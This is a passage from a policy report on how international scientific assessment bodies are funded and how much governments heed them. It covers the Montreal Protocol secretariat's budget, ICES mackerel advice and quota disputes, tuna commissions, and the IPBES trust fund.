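Meetings then resumed, and the balance fell to $4.7 million by the end of 2025. According to the yearly accounts in the Ozone Secretariat's April note, *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026), the secretariat spent $22.1 million from 2022 to 2025 and collected $11.5 million of the contributions due for those years. Of the $10.6 million gap, $7.7 million arose because the parties had set contributions below what the secretariat went on to spend, and $2.9 million because countries did not pay what they owed in the year it fell due. These figures suggest that late payment was not the main cause of the trouble, although in July 2026 one delegate called countries that pay late the "root cause". The balance fell by less than the whole gap, presumably because some old debts came in.

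Since then, the parties have been raising contributions back towards the budget, so late payment has become the larger problem. In 2025, late payments accounted for $1.3 million of a $2.0 million gap. Over the past eleven years, the fund has collected an average of 73 per cent of each year's contributions on time.

The parties asked the secretariat for ways to save money on meetings, and it offered three scenarios. In all three, the parties set contributions equal to the budget from 2027 and the secretariat spends 85 per cent of the budget. The fund must hold a reserve of 15 per cent of the annual budget.

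| Scenario | Meetings | Budget for 2028 | Balance falls below the reserve if parties pay 70% on time | If they pay 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no change | Summer working group and yearly meeting of the parties, both in person | $6.10 million | 2029 | 2031 |
| B: longer yearly meeting | Working group online, meeting of the parties two days longer | $5.04 million | 2030 | Not by 2031 |
| C: meeting of the parties every two years | Working group in the years between | $4.37 million | 2030 | Not by 2031 |

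Cutting meetings slows the fall in the balance by less than the amount cut from the budget, because contributions shrink with the budget. With 70 per cent of contributions paid on time, scenario C would cut the 2028 budget by $1.7 million but reduce that year's fall in the balance by only about $260,000. If countries paid 80 per cent on time instead, the balance would fall by about $610,000 less without any cuts. In July, India, supported by 14 other countries, argued that the treaty's operations would remain at risk even after substantial cuts if payment stayed at 75 per cent.

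The scenarios would also change how often the panels report to governments. Under scenario C, progress reports could come every four years instead of annually, and the science and environmental effects panels might not need to meet in person in some years. The possible savings are small, since panel meetings and travel would take only $405,000 of the 2028 budget if nothing changed. India and its supporters argued that online meetings would exclude some developing countries and that less frequent meetings would leave a backlog of decisions. Australia favoured a meeting of the parties every two years, because one year is often too short to see what a decision has achieved. Norway wanted any changes to begin as a trial.

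In Kigali the parties adopted none of the three scenarios. According to the secretariat's summary, they agreed to shorten the 2027 working group from five days to four as a trial, to have the technology panel present its progress report online, and to use software to translate documents. The committees on foams and methyl bromide will normally report every two years, and some in-person technical meetings will be held less often. EcoPortal reports that the parties set the 2027 budget at $5,767,520. That is about $145,000 less than the secretariat's no-growth proposal. The parties did not change the four-yearly assessment.

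### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

A sceptic can explain the treaty's success without mentioning the panels. The few companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements themselves. The harm, which included skin cancer, threatened voters in the countries that used the most CFCs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the United States expected the benefits of controls to exceed the costs by so much that acting was plainly in its interest. If this explanation is right, the panels gave governments good reasons for something they already wanted to do.

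The ease of the ozone problem cannot by itself explain why governments acted when they did, because the chemicals and their makers were largely the same in 1977 as in 1987. In 1977 a UN conference adopted an action plan for the ozone layer and set up a committee to coordinate the work. In 1985 governments agreed a convention, but it contained no controls on the chemicals. Assessment alone does not explain the timing either, since a decade of it produced no controls until after scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

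It is also clearer now than it was at the time that substitutes were within reach. Electronics firms, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a CFC that had no obvious replacement in 1987. Within a few years they had moved to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, often at lower cost. Parson argues that the committees helped to find and spread solutions like these, so the assessment process was part of the reason the change was easy. A sceptic can reply that the firms would have searched just as hard once the limits began to constrain them. The committees' more distinctive contribution was to tell governments, before they set the next deadline, that the search was succeeding.

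Some problems under the treaty have turned out much harder than CFCs, even though the panels and the mandate are the same. Aircraft engines and cargo holds still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires. The fire suppression committee expects recycled supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years, while aircraft now in production will need the gas for at least 50 years. The committee's repeated warnings to the parties have not solved the problem, because manufacturers hesitate to commit to the leading alternative while regulators are still deciding what to do about PFAS.

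HFCs are the best evidence against the sceptic. Cutting them benefits the climate and not the ozone layer, so no country captures much of the gain, and demand for cooling is growing fast. Even so, world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their initial targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The panels do not explain all of this progress. Chemical companies again had newer products to sell, the European Union had already limited HFCs at home, and the Multilateral Fund had paid for national plans in 91 countries. Still, the treaty's arrangements, including the panels, have worked on a problem that countries had much less self-interest in solving.

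Some of the clearest evidence of the panels' influence comes from governments that want to avoid an assessment. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the panels for information on nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from agriculture and which Lesotho called the last ozone-depleting substance that the treaty does not control. Lesotho said it wanted an assessment and did not necessarily expect the parties to start work on the issue. It then withdrew the proposal to allow further consultation among African countries. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and five other countries still objected, arguing as though a report would lead to controls. They said that a new commitment could put existing efforts at risk and that many developing economies depend on farming.

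## Advice ordered and paid for by its users: fisheries

A treaty obliges governments to convene the ozone panels, whereas ICES, the North Atlantic fisheries council, produces advice for regular customers. Every year the European Union, Norway, Britain and a few others order advice from it on particular fish stocks. For some of the largest stocks, ministers then set quotas far above the catch it advises.

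### Members and customers

ICES has 20 member countries and a secretariat of several dozen people in Copenhagen. ICES (2025) counts about 5,000 experts from 800 institutes in its network, in some 150 expert groups. *Role of ICES advice in European fisheries management*, by Kirkegaard, a former chair of the ICES advisory committee, puts the number who take part in any one year at 1,600. Most of them work for national fisheries institutes, which pay their salaries. ICES suspended Russia's delegates and scientists in March 2022, although Russian boats still fish several of the stocks it assesses.

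ICES member countries pay a yearly contribution, and whoever requests advice pays for it separately. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with ICES, Britain accepts a policy of "100% cost recovery". Britain orders *recurring advice*, a yearly package on listed stocks and on the state of the sea, and can add one-off requests at a price agreed each time. It pays in advance and settles the difference once ICES has its audited accounts. If the work costs more than planned, Britain pays the excess, but ICES must warn it within ten working days of learning that costs will rise. Customers divide the cost of assessing the stocks they share.

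Other customers have similar agreements, including Norway and the salmon commission, NASCO, which signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022). ICES's *Advice release dates* lists the customers for each item in its 2025 calendar. For example, the EU alone ordered the advice on southern horse mackerel, while the EU, Norway and Britain ordered the advice on North Sea stocks. Customers meet ICES each January to review the past year's advice and discuss priorities.

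The British agreement is not legally binding, and either side can end it with a year's notice. It is stable because the ministry must set catch limits every winter and so needs a figure every autumn. The published agreement shows a row of Xs instead of the 2025 budget for recurring advice.

ICES commits to giving advice free from political influence and having its technical basis independently peer reviewed. It should also discuss changes to the format of the advice with Britain, preferably getting its approval, and on request it will calculate catches under Britain's own management plans. A customer can therefore influence which alternatives appear beside the advised figure but cannot change the figure itself. In the mackerel dispute, governments adopted one of those alternatives.

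### From the survey to the advised catch

The advice on north-east Atlantic mackerel begins with four kinds of data. Laboratories sample the commercial catch to find the age and weight of the fish. Every three years, research ships count mackerel eggs to estimate the number of spawning adults. A summer trawl survey covers the Nordic Seas, and scientists tag fish with radio chips that scanners can detect in the catch. The 2026 trawl survey found more two-year-old mackerel than the average since 2018 (*IESSNS survey report 2026*, 2026).

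National laboratories enter their catch data in a standard spreadsheet and send it to the coordinator for each stock. If a country has not sampled part of its catch, the coordinator uses samples from the most similar fleet, area and season. Alvarez, Jacobsen and colleagues describe this process in *Working Group on Widely Distributed Stocks (WGWIDE)* (2025) and note that there are no fixed criteria for choosing the substitute samples.

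The expert group then fits a statistical model that estimates how many fish of each age were alive in each year. Members of the group audit each other's stocks, checking the data, the draft advice and, if time permits, the computer code. The method normally changes only at a deeper review called a *benchmark*, which mackerel last had in 2025.

The timetable for the 2027 advice in ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026) gave the expert group one week, starting on 26 August. A drafting group had three days in September to review the expert group's work and write the advice. Final approval was due on 24 September and publication on 30 September.

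ICES uses a published rule to turn its estimate of a fish stock into a catch. *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) shows how the rule worked for 2026. Scientists measure fishing pressure as a rate, F, and for mackerel a rate of 0.191 should give the largest catch over the long run. ICES uses that rate when the spawning stock is above a trigger of 4.12 million tonnes and reduces it in proportion when the stock is below the trigger. The spawning stock in 2025 was 2.74 million tonnes, so F = 0.191 × 2.74 ÷ 4.12 = 0.127, which would mean a catch of 299,010 tonnes.

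The stock was also below a second threshold, 3.07 million tonnes, under which mackerel may produce too few young. In that situation ICES looks for a catch that gives the stock an even chance of being back above the threshold by the following year. This reduced the rate to 0.072 and the advised catch to 174,357 tonnes, 70 per cent less than the previous year's advice.

ICES presents the figure to governments in October. For stocks that lie mainly in EU waters, the European Commission proposes a limit and fisheries ministers decide, in December for most Atlantic stocks. For mackerel, the coastal states have to agree on a limit among themselves.

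### Who collects the data

ICES does not collect primary data and has no authority over the institutes that do. EU law obliges member states to run sampling programmes and research surveys, and the EU's fisheries fund pays part of the cost. Other countries collect data under their own laws and budgets, and Britain's agreement commits it to providing whatever data ICES needs for the advice Britain has ordered. The price of the advice therefore covers only the work done after the data are collected.

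Alvarez and colleagues credit the EU's sampling rules with part of the improvement in data over the years, but they list problems that national laboratories have not fixed. Some countries provide too few fish ages or none, records of discarded mackerel are incomplete, and occasionally a country sends nothing, leaving the group with yearly totals from the EU's statistics office. In April 2026 ICES called for continued investment in data collection programmes and credited long-term spending by the EU and national governments with helping to reduce overfishing (*Fisheries data collection*, 2026).

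### How closely EU limits follow the advice

*Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary, Smart and colleagues, 2011) compared EU catch limits with the scientific advice from 1987 to 2011. Ministers set the limit above the advice in 68 per cent of decisions, and the limits were about a third higher on average. In the paper's simulations, limits inflated in this way made fish stocks much more likely to collapse within forty years.

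Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, made the same comparison for 2001 to 2015. About seven in ten limits were above the advice, but the average excess was smaller, around 20 per cent, and shrank over the period. Denmark and Britain received the most tonnage above the advice, and Spain and Portugal had the largest percentage excess.

The two periods overlap, so the studies do not give a clean before-and-after comparison. They also count small and large stocks equally, and neither can show what ministers would have chosen without advice. The decline in the excess is still informative, because ICES sold advice throughout and its customers overruled it more in the 1990s. The law did change. The EU's 2013 fisheries reform required ministers to reduce fishing, by 2020 at the latest, to the rate that gives the largest long-run catch, which gave the Commission and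 campaigners a legal standard to hold ministers to.

The Commission has proposed 2027 catch limits for 11 stocks that the EU manages alone, six of them at that rate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (2026). The Commission wants to cut the limit for sole in the Bay of Biscay by 15 per cent and raise the limit for anglerfish in Iberian waters by 22 per cent. Ministers will decide in December.

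Fishing pressure across assessed stocks averages 0.74 of the target rate. The Pelagic Advisory Council, which represents the fishing industry and other interested groups, warned in *PelAC response to the 2026 fishing opportunities communication* (2025) that such an average is misleading for the large stocks that the EU shares with its neighbours. The council's members depend heavily on those stocks.

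### Mackerel and the quarrel over shares

From 2000 to 2008, the agreed mackerel catch limit was never more than 8 per cent above the ICES advice, or above the top of the range when ICES gave one. But catches exceeded the advice by about 18 per cent on average.

Then the mackerel spread north-west. Iceland landed 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroe Islands' landings rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Both wanted quotas that reflected where the mackerel now were, and the countries that already held quotas did not want to give up that much. Governments began setting their own quotas, and the combined total has been above ICES's advice ever since. ICES calculates that catches have exceeded its advice by 39 per cent on average since 2010.

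| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Agreed limit or sum of quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 694,000 | 683,000 | 771,588 | 11% |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 39% over the top of the range |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 1,031,828 | 12% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |
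| 2026 | 174,357 | about 433,000 | about 400,000 (expected) | about 129% |

The governments sometimes accepted the scientific advice and still exceeded it. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that in October 2024 they agreed on a total of 576,958 tonnes for 2025, exactly the advised figure. They put off deciding how to divide it, and the quotas they then declared separately came to 32 per cent more. A count of adopted recommendations would score this as a success. Each government has a reason to set a high quota, since a country that cuts its quota alone leaves more fish for the others to catch. ICES cannot help with this, because its advice covers the total catch and not how to divide it.

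The countries that fish Norwegian spring-spawning herring have also failed to agree on how to divide the catch since 2013, and their combined quotas have exceeded ICES's advice throughout that time. They did agree on a long-term plan in 2018, which ICES judged precautionary and follows in its yearly advice.

The mackerel advice for 2026 made the quarrel worse because it called for such a deep cut. Ireland's seafood agency, BIM, estimated that the cut would reduce the country's mackerel quota from 39,914 tonnes to about 10,907. Ocean and Coastal Futures reported that the EU proposed following the advice anyway, but Britain and most other coastal states voted the proposal down. In December 2025 Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands made their own deal. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* sets the total catch at 299,010 tonnes and gives the four 79.45 per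 cent of it.

That total is 71 per cent above the advice, but ICES had listed it among the alternatives. It is the catch that ICES's ordinary rule gives before the extra reduction for a stock below the second threshold. On ICES's estimates, the four governments accepted a modest extra risk. The chance of the stock still being below the threshold in 2027 was 50 per cent at the advised catch, 57 per cent at 299,010 tonnes and 79 per cent if catches stayed at their 2025 level. Even with no fishing, it was 39 per cent.

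But the quotas exceeded the total. The four-party deal left about a fifth of the fish for everyone else, and the European Commission (2026) warned that Russia alone had been setting itself a quota of 110,000 tonnes, around 35 per cent of the total. The Commission put the coastal states' own quotas at about 108 per cent of the total. Together with Russia's, that makes about 433,000 tonnes, or two and a half times the advised catch. World Fishing reported that the coastal states' quotas would have reached almost 118 per cent without the deal.

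The EU, left out of the deal, set a provisional quota for the first half of 2026 in line with the advice. In June the EU, Britain and Iceland closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying mackerel above an agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

### Doubts about the science, and pressure on it

Governments and fishing companies also had reasons to question the figures. The Pelagic Advisory Council complained in its *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026) that the expert group and the drafting group had made conflicting recommendations on the 2026 mackerel advice. ICES acknowledged that the forecast was sensitive to its assumptions. Fish aged two and three made up more than 40 per cent of the spawning stock predicted for 2027, and their numbers came from assumptions about breeding rather than from the assessment.

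The 2025 benchmark had also raised the estimate of the stock's past size. An Icelandic member of parliament, Sigurjón Thórðarson, told FiskerForum that the stock had therefore been much larger than anyone believed, and that this cast doubt on claims of overfishing. Two Norwegian scientists, Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug, replied that a larger estimate changes the advised catch very little, because the recommended fishing rate is adjusted along with it. Their arithmetic is right, since the benchmark raised the thresholds as well as the stock estimate.

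An earlier revision did change the advice. In 2018 ICES advised a catch of 318,403 tonnes for 2019, and coastal states chose 653,438. ICES then re-examined how its model used the tagging data and raised its advice to 770,358 tonnes. The states' chosen catch was therefore about double the original advice but below the corrected figure. ICES's published history lists only the corrected figure, so it does not show that the states exceeded the advice they were first given or that ICES later corrected it.

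In June 2026 Britain, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands asked ICES to test rules that would always allow some mackerel fishing, however small the stock. They offered their own experts to run the simulations. ICES accepted the work, subject to review by its expert and drafting groups, and agreed to list any options that proved precautionary. But it refused to let the results affect the headline advice, because the request did not come from all the stock's managers.

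The 2027 advice, published on 30 September, put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the second threshold, and doubled the advised catch to 352,938 tonnes. That was still an 11 per cent cut in actual catches, as Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique* (2026) noted. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) quotes Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, as saying the improvement "vindicates" the governments' decision on the 2026 limit.

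The decision deserves only part of the credit. In *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, Salthaug attributes the result partly to the cut in catches and partly to a good number of two-year-olds joining the stock. Those fish hatched in 2024, before the deal. Salthaug also puts the risk of the stock falling below the threshold in 2028 at 33 per cent, even if governments follow the new advice.

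### Three ways to staff tuna science

The commissions that manage tuna also need yearly advice on shared stocks, and they obtain it in three different ways.

| Commission | Who assesses the stocks | Who pays them | Where pressure could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (eastern Pacific) | Its own scientific staff | All members, through the commission's budget | Members choose the director and approve the budget |
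| International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) | Scientists from member governments | Mostly their own governments | The scientists' employers also defend national fleets |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | The Pacific Community, a regional organisation, under contract | All members, through the commission's budget | The provider depends on renewal, and most of its members are island states with a stake in the fishery |

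The Inter-American staff can recommend a measure without first getting national scientists to agree. This makes the advice more independent but does not make members follow it. In 2008 the staff recommended that the large net-fishing fleet stop fishing for about twelve weeks. Members could not agree, and no measure for the main tropical tunas was in force that year. In 2009 members adopted a 59-day closure.

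ICCAT's system looks the most exposed to national pressure, yet its scientists gave unwelcome advice on bluefin tuna. In 2006 they recommended a catch of about 15,000 tonnes in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. Governments set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and the scientists later estimated that year's catch at 61,000. In 2008 independent reviewers reported that many people regarded the fishery's management as an "international disgrace". The reviewers blamed member governments for poor data and weak compliance. Then Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in bluefin. In late 2009 ICCAT cut the 2010 limit to 13,500 tonnes, within the range its scientists had advised, and the stock later recovered strongly. The staffing model cannot explain the cut, because the scientists and their employers were the same before and after it, but the threat of losing the export market probably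 can.

The Western and Central Pacific commission pays a little under $1 million a year for its core science, judging by its budgets around 2020. The price is low partly because the Pacific Community, which does the work, already employed tuna scientists and held much of the data. The Inter-American commission's whole budget was roughly $8 million, but that also paid for a laboratory in Panama and for monitoring the fleet, so the two figures are not directly comparable. ICCAT has no equivalent figure because its member countries pay for most of its science through their own payrolls.

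The western Pacific has the best record of the three regions, with its four main tuna stocks in good condition. When new growth data improved the estimate for bigeye tuna in 2017, the region's governments relaxed some restrictions within months. Island states control much of the fishing ground and sell access by the day, which gives them a direct financial interest in healthy stocks, so a contracted provider might do less well where nobody has such an interest.

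### What steady money secured

ICES's record has a mackerel entry for every year from 1987, through the quarrel with Iceland, Britain's departure from the EU and the suspension of Russia. Governments that rejected the advice kept ordering it. Britain agreed in 2024 to pay for more mackerel advice, voted against following the advice in 2025, and made an extra request in 2026. The regular income also pays for corrections, such as benchmarks, which sometimes embarrass ICES and which a body funded one grant at a time might postpone.

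The same income did not fill the gaps in national data, because ICES cannot use its customers' fees to make a country sample its fleet. It also did not bring the mackerel quotas down to the advised catch. Customers were paying for an estimate of the total catch they could safely take, which did not settle who would take less.

Catches might have been higher without the advice, though, and the 2026 mackerel season supports this. The expected catch was 2.3 times what ICES advised, but about half the previous year's. Scarcity alone would probably not have forced so large a cut so quickly, because mackerel gather in dense shoals that boats can find even when the stock is low. The four governments also took their limit from ICES's table. If they would otherwise have let catches continue at the 2025 level, the advice kept around 355,000 tonnes of fish in the sea. That is an upper estimate, because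 rising prices, supermarkets' complaints and the governments' own scientists might have led to some reduction anyway.

Wider evidence supports the same conclusion. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020) compiled estimates for stocks that supply about half of the world's marine catch. On average, stocks with scientific assessments were increasing. Compared with these, stocks in regions with less developed management were fished at about three times the rate and were roughly half as abundant. However, countries that pay for assessments usually also pay for inspectors and patrol vessels, so some of the difference is due to enforcement rather than the assessments.

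## A voluntary trust fund: the biodiversity platform

ICES's customers pay for the advice they order, whereas the more than 150 governments in IPBES, the biodiversity platform, commission reports together and then each decide whether to contribute any money. The platform delivered 14 assessments between February 2016 and February 2026, including one that helped to shape a global agreement on nature, but it was short of money for much of that time.

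### From one-off reports to a standing body

Many scientists worked on the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, but the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored it. UNEP had commissioned it before the parties first met, so they did not choose its questions or nominate its authors.

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which ran from 2001 to 2005, involved its intended readers more. Its board included representatives of several environmental treaties, and about 1,360 experts helped assess the state of the world's ecosystems and the benefits people get from them. But governments did not approve the findings, and nobody was responsible for updating them afterwards.

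In January 2005 a conference in Paris proposed talks on a permanent body. The talks took seven years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. France supported regional consultations until 2007, and in 2008 these merged with UNEP's follow-up to the Millennium Assessment. Governments then met in Malaysia, Kenya and South Korea before recommending a platform in June 2010. The UN General Assembly asked UNEP to set it up, and in April 2012 governments meeting in Panama City founded IPBES and chose Bonn for its secretariat.

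The founders of IPBES corrected the main fault of the 1995 report by letting governments and treaty bodies request assessments, but they made members' contributions voluntary. The parties to the biodiversity convention, many of them the same governments, share the cost of its secretariat by an agreed scale. The convention's core budget for 2025 was about $21.7 million, judging by the 13 per cent share set out in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Administration of the Nagoya Protocol and budget for the trust funds* (2024). That is nearly three times what IPBES spends in a year.

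### A secretariat of twenty

The Bonn secretariat had grown to twenty people by December 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024). That month governments approved two assessments, and four more were in production. UNEP employs the staff, but on policy and programme matters they answer only to the plenary. Stott and colleagues, who reviewed the platform in 2025, heard that UNEP's procurement and recruitment systems caused delays and extra costs.

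The two elected groups that supervise the work, a Bureau of ten members and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25, are also small, and their members volunteer their time. At the time of the review, all but one of the panel's members were natural scientists, although recent reports dealt with business, economic change and the causes of political inaction.

The trust fund pays about half the cost of each technical support unit, and the unit's host pays the rest. In 2022, for example, Norway gave $300,000 to the unit for training, and Japan gave $212,300 to the unit for the invasive species report, according to IPBES's *Dispositifs financiers et budgétaires pour la Plateforme* (2023). A unit for an assessment closes six months after governments approve the report, so the people who know the findings best move to other jobs when officials are just beginning to read it.

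In 2025, the UN's internal auditors (OIOS) confirmed that the secretariat was carrying out the work programme effectively, but were concerned about whether it had enough staff for its workload. Governments had caused part of that workload by ordering several assessments at once. The public record of OIOS's *Audit of the United Nations Environment Programme secretariat* (2025) lists two important recommendations, neither of them implemented.

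### Twenty donors

In *IPBES*, a commentary published by the French think tank IDDRI, Rankovic and Laurans (2017) counted twenty paying members out of 126. By February 2026 the platform had 153 members and still only about twenty regular donors. A few of these provide most of the money.

| Donor | Cash paid into the trust fund, 2018–2022 | Share of all government cash |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $6.37 million | 26% |
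| European Union | $3.79 million | 15% |
| France | $2.38 million | 10% |
| United States | $2.24 million | 9% |
| United Kingdom | $2.07 million | 8% |
| Norway | $1.99 million | 8% |
| Netherlands | $1.42 million | 6% |
| All other governments | $4.55 million | 18% |

These figures, added up from IPBES's yearly accounts, leave out money for hosting plenary sessions. Some donors pay irregularly. The European Union gave nothing in 2018, $2.16 million in 2019, nothing in 2020 and $1.22 million in 2021. Few governments pledge money in advance. In May 2023 the platform had pledges of $1.5 million, including $1.1 million from Germany, towards a provisional 2024 budget of $10.1 million.

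Companies, foundations and prizes brought in $1.27 million in 2022, almost a quarter of that year's income. This was exceptional because $553,000 came with a prize that IPBES shared with the IPCC, including a $20,000 fee donated by the jury's chair, Angela Merkel. Other donors that year included the insurer AXA, the luxury group Kering and the clothing company H&M. UNEP checks such donors before IPBES accepts their money, but IPBES still has reason to be careful because it reports on how business harms nature. Stott and colleagues recommended seeking private money with clear safeguards against conflicts of interest, but expected it to remain far below what governments give, partly because donors get little visibility and no tax relief.

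### Why the reserve runs out around 2028

According to Stott and colleagues, the platform spends $7–8 million a year, while its income has ranged from $4 million to $7 million. They expected income to stay near the bottom of that range. Large one-off gifts and low spending during the pandemic had left a reserve of about $10 million.

The date depends on the gap between spending and income. The table assumes that the reserve stood at $10 million at the end of 2025. IPBES's financial rules require it to keep back a tenth of its average yearly budget, or about $1 million. If the reserve includes this sum, IPBES can spend about $9 million of the $10 million.

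| Yearly spending | Yearly income | Shortfall | When the $9 million is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | $4 million | $3 million | End of 2028 |
| $8 million | $4 million | $4 million | Spring 2028 |
| $7.5 million | $5.5 million | $2 million | Mid-2030 |
| $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | Mid-2027 |

The reviewers' date therefore holds only if income stays low. The last row assumes the platform spends its whole budget, which governments set at about $10 million a year for 2025 to 2027. The platform usually spends much less.

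In May 2023 the secretariat forecast that, even with its usual savings and an income of $5.5 million a year, the fund would have only $0.3 million left at the end of 2025. The fund instead held about $10 million when Stott and colleagues reported in November 2025. Donors may therefore have learned to discount the secretariat's warnings, and another large gift could again delay the date when the money runs out. But the secretariat cannot rely on a possible gift to hire permanent staff.

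The timing matters because the platform's second Global Assessment, its most important report in years, is also due in 2028. According to the IPCC (2026), it will cover progress towards the targets that governments agreed in 2022.

### Reports that waited for money

The dispute over the 2017 budget shows that a shortage can affect planned work before any money runs out. IPBES's *Report of the Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2017) records that at the Bonn plenary that March, Germany warned that committed funds did not cover even the assessments already under way, and promised $1.1 million for the year. Three other reports that governments had included in the work programme were waiting to start, on invasive species, the sustainable use of wild species and the different ways in which people value nature.

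Rankovic and Laurans describe how the dispute over money soured the rest of the meeting. Donors resented paying alone and thought that other members asked for too much work. Members that did not pay suspected donors of wanting to shrink the programme, and some argued that only developed countries should contribute. In that atmosphere, few delegations challenged US proposals that, in Rankovic and Laurans's view, could have paralysed the platform within a year. Governments finally agreed on what the two called a "survival" budget for 2018.

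Governments started two of the delayed reports in 2018 and the third, on invasive species, in 2019. They approved the first two in July 2022 and the third in September 2023. They had already adopted a global target in December 2022 to halve the rate at which invasive species establish themselves, so the full assessment came nine months too late to inform it. The pandemic also slowed the work, but a report started in 2017 would probably have come out in time.

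The platform then lost some of its ability to raise money, because the post of its only private fundraising officer was vacant from August 2022 to August 2024. The vacancy may have been due to slow recruitment rather than the budget. In February 2026 the plenary urged the executive secretary to reinforce the fundraising unit "within budgetary limits", which leaves little room to do so.

At that meeting governments also chose not to commission another assessment. The platform's two elected groups had narrowed the requests to four topics: pollution, poverty, cities and climate change. Pollution was the clear favourite. On the third day delegates discussed the cost and likely uptake of different kinds of report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 February 2026* (2026). They accepted the groups' advice to wait, partly because of the finances, but also because they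 wanted governments to make more use of existing reports and needed time to consider the recommendations of Stott and colleagues.

The next plenary will take up the question in the second half of 2027. A standard four-year assessment that began then could not finish before the current work programme ends in 2030, so any pollution assessment within the programme would have to be shorter. The assessment of biodiversity monitoring, which was expected to be finished in 2026, cannot be published until the same plenary.

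### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, including IPBES (Media India Group, *Global biodiversity body IPBES concerned over US withdrawal*, 2026). The United States was a founding member of IPBES. It has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so IPBES was one of the few places where it had a full vote on global biodiversity work.

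The direct loss of American money is smaller than the publicity suggests. After the quarrel of 2017, the United States kept paying just under $500,000 a year through 2020, then $750,000 in 2021. It paid nothing into the core budget in 2022 but gave $1.3 million towards the next plenary. The platform's chair, David Obura, told the February meeting that it needed another $2.5 million a year. The American contribution, which averaged $560,000 a year from 2018 to 2021, would account for less than a quarter of that. Most of the gap comes from the members that have never paid.

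If the platform raised $2.5 million a year on top of an income of $4 million, its yearly shortfall would drop to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and the reserve would last at least six years. The first pledges after the withdrawal, made in Manchester, fell well short of that. France promised an additional €300,000. Japan promised $200,000, but it had already been giving about $190,000 a year. Britain's £500,000 for 2026 was £800,000 less than it gave in 2025, a drop larger than the French and Japanese pledges combined. Donors sometimes add money later, as the Netherlands did in December 2024 with an extra €900,000. But the platform was competing for help with the climate panel, which had a similar deficit, according to the IPCC (2026).

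The loss of expertise may matter more. IPBES described American scientists and officials as among its most engaged contributors, in a statement reproduced in *United States’ Announced Intention to Withdraw from Participation in IPBES* (Maine Environmental News, 2026). Pamela McElwee co-chaired the 2024 report on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, and Stephen Polasky co-chaired the one on business; both are American. American scientists can still join author teams if a university or other organisation nominates them. But such nominees can fill only a fifth of the places, and Americans will compete for these with everyone else whose government did not nominate them.

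### From the Global Assessment to the biodiversity framework

IPBES's strongest claim to policy influence is its Global Assessment, which governments approved in Paris in May 2019. The secretariat had planned it to be ready when the parties to the biodiversity convention reviewed their 2020 targets and negotiated new ones. Its estimate that a million species face extinction made headlines around the world, and Stott and colleagues credit this publicity with bringing the report to ministers' attention.

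Three and a half years later, in December 2022, the parties adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of goals and targets for halting the loss of nature. Its opening section cites the Global Assessment and repeats the figure of a million species. It also lists the assessment's five direct causes of loss, which are changes in land and sea use, overexploitation, climate change, pollution and invasive species. Together, the first eight targets address all five. Stott and colleagues conclude that the assessment's account of causes fed into the framework and into the European Union's biodiversity strategy.

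This is good evidence of uptake but weaker evidence of influence. The Millennium Assessment had named the same five causes in 2005, and the parties' targets for 2020 already covered them, so negotiators would probably have produced a similar list without IPBES. The framework's most famous promise, to conserve 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030, came from campaigners, other scientists and a coalition of governments. IPBES could not have proposed it, because its rules bar it from prescribing policy.

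The assessment more plausibly changed the terms of the negotiation. Governments had approved its summary line by line, so a delegation could not easily dispute the scale of the problem two years later. Its account of indirect causes, such as consumption and harmful subsidies, also gave supporters of targets on business and finance an agreed source to cite. Process tracing of the framework's drafts could show whether any clause depended on the assessment.

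The report on pollinators, from February 2016, had a quicker effect. The convention's parties endorsed its main messages that December, and 13 countries formed a coalition at the same meeting to protect pollinators. Ten months is fast for international policy, and it helped that the convention has a set procedure for IPBES's work. The convention's scientific advisers examine each report, and the parties then consider what to do with it.

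### Why national governments use the reports less

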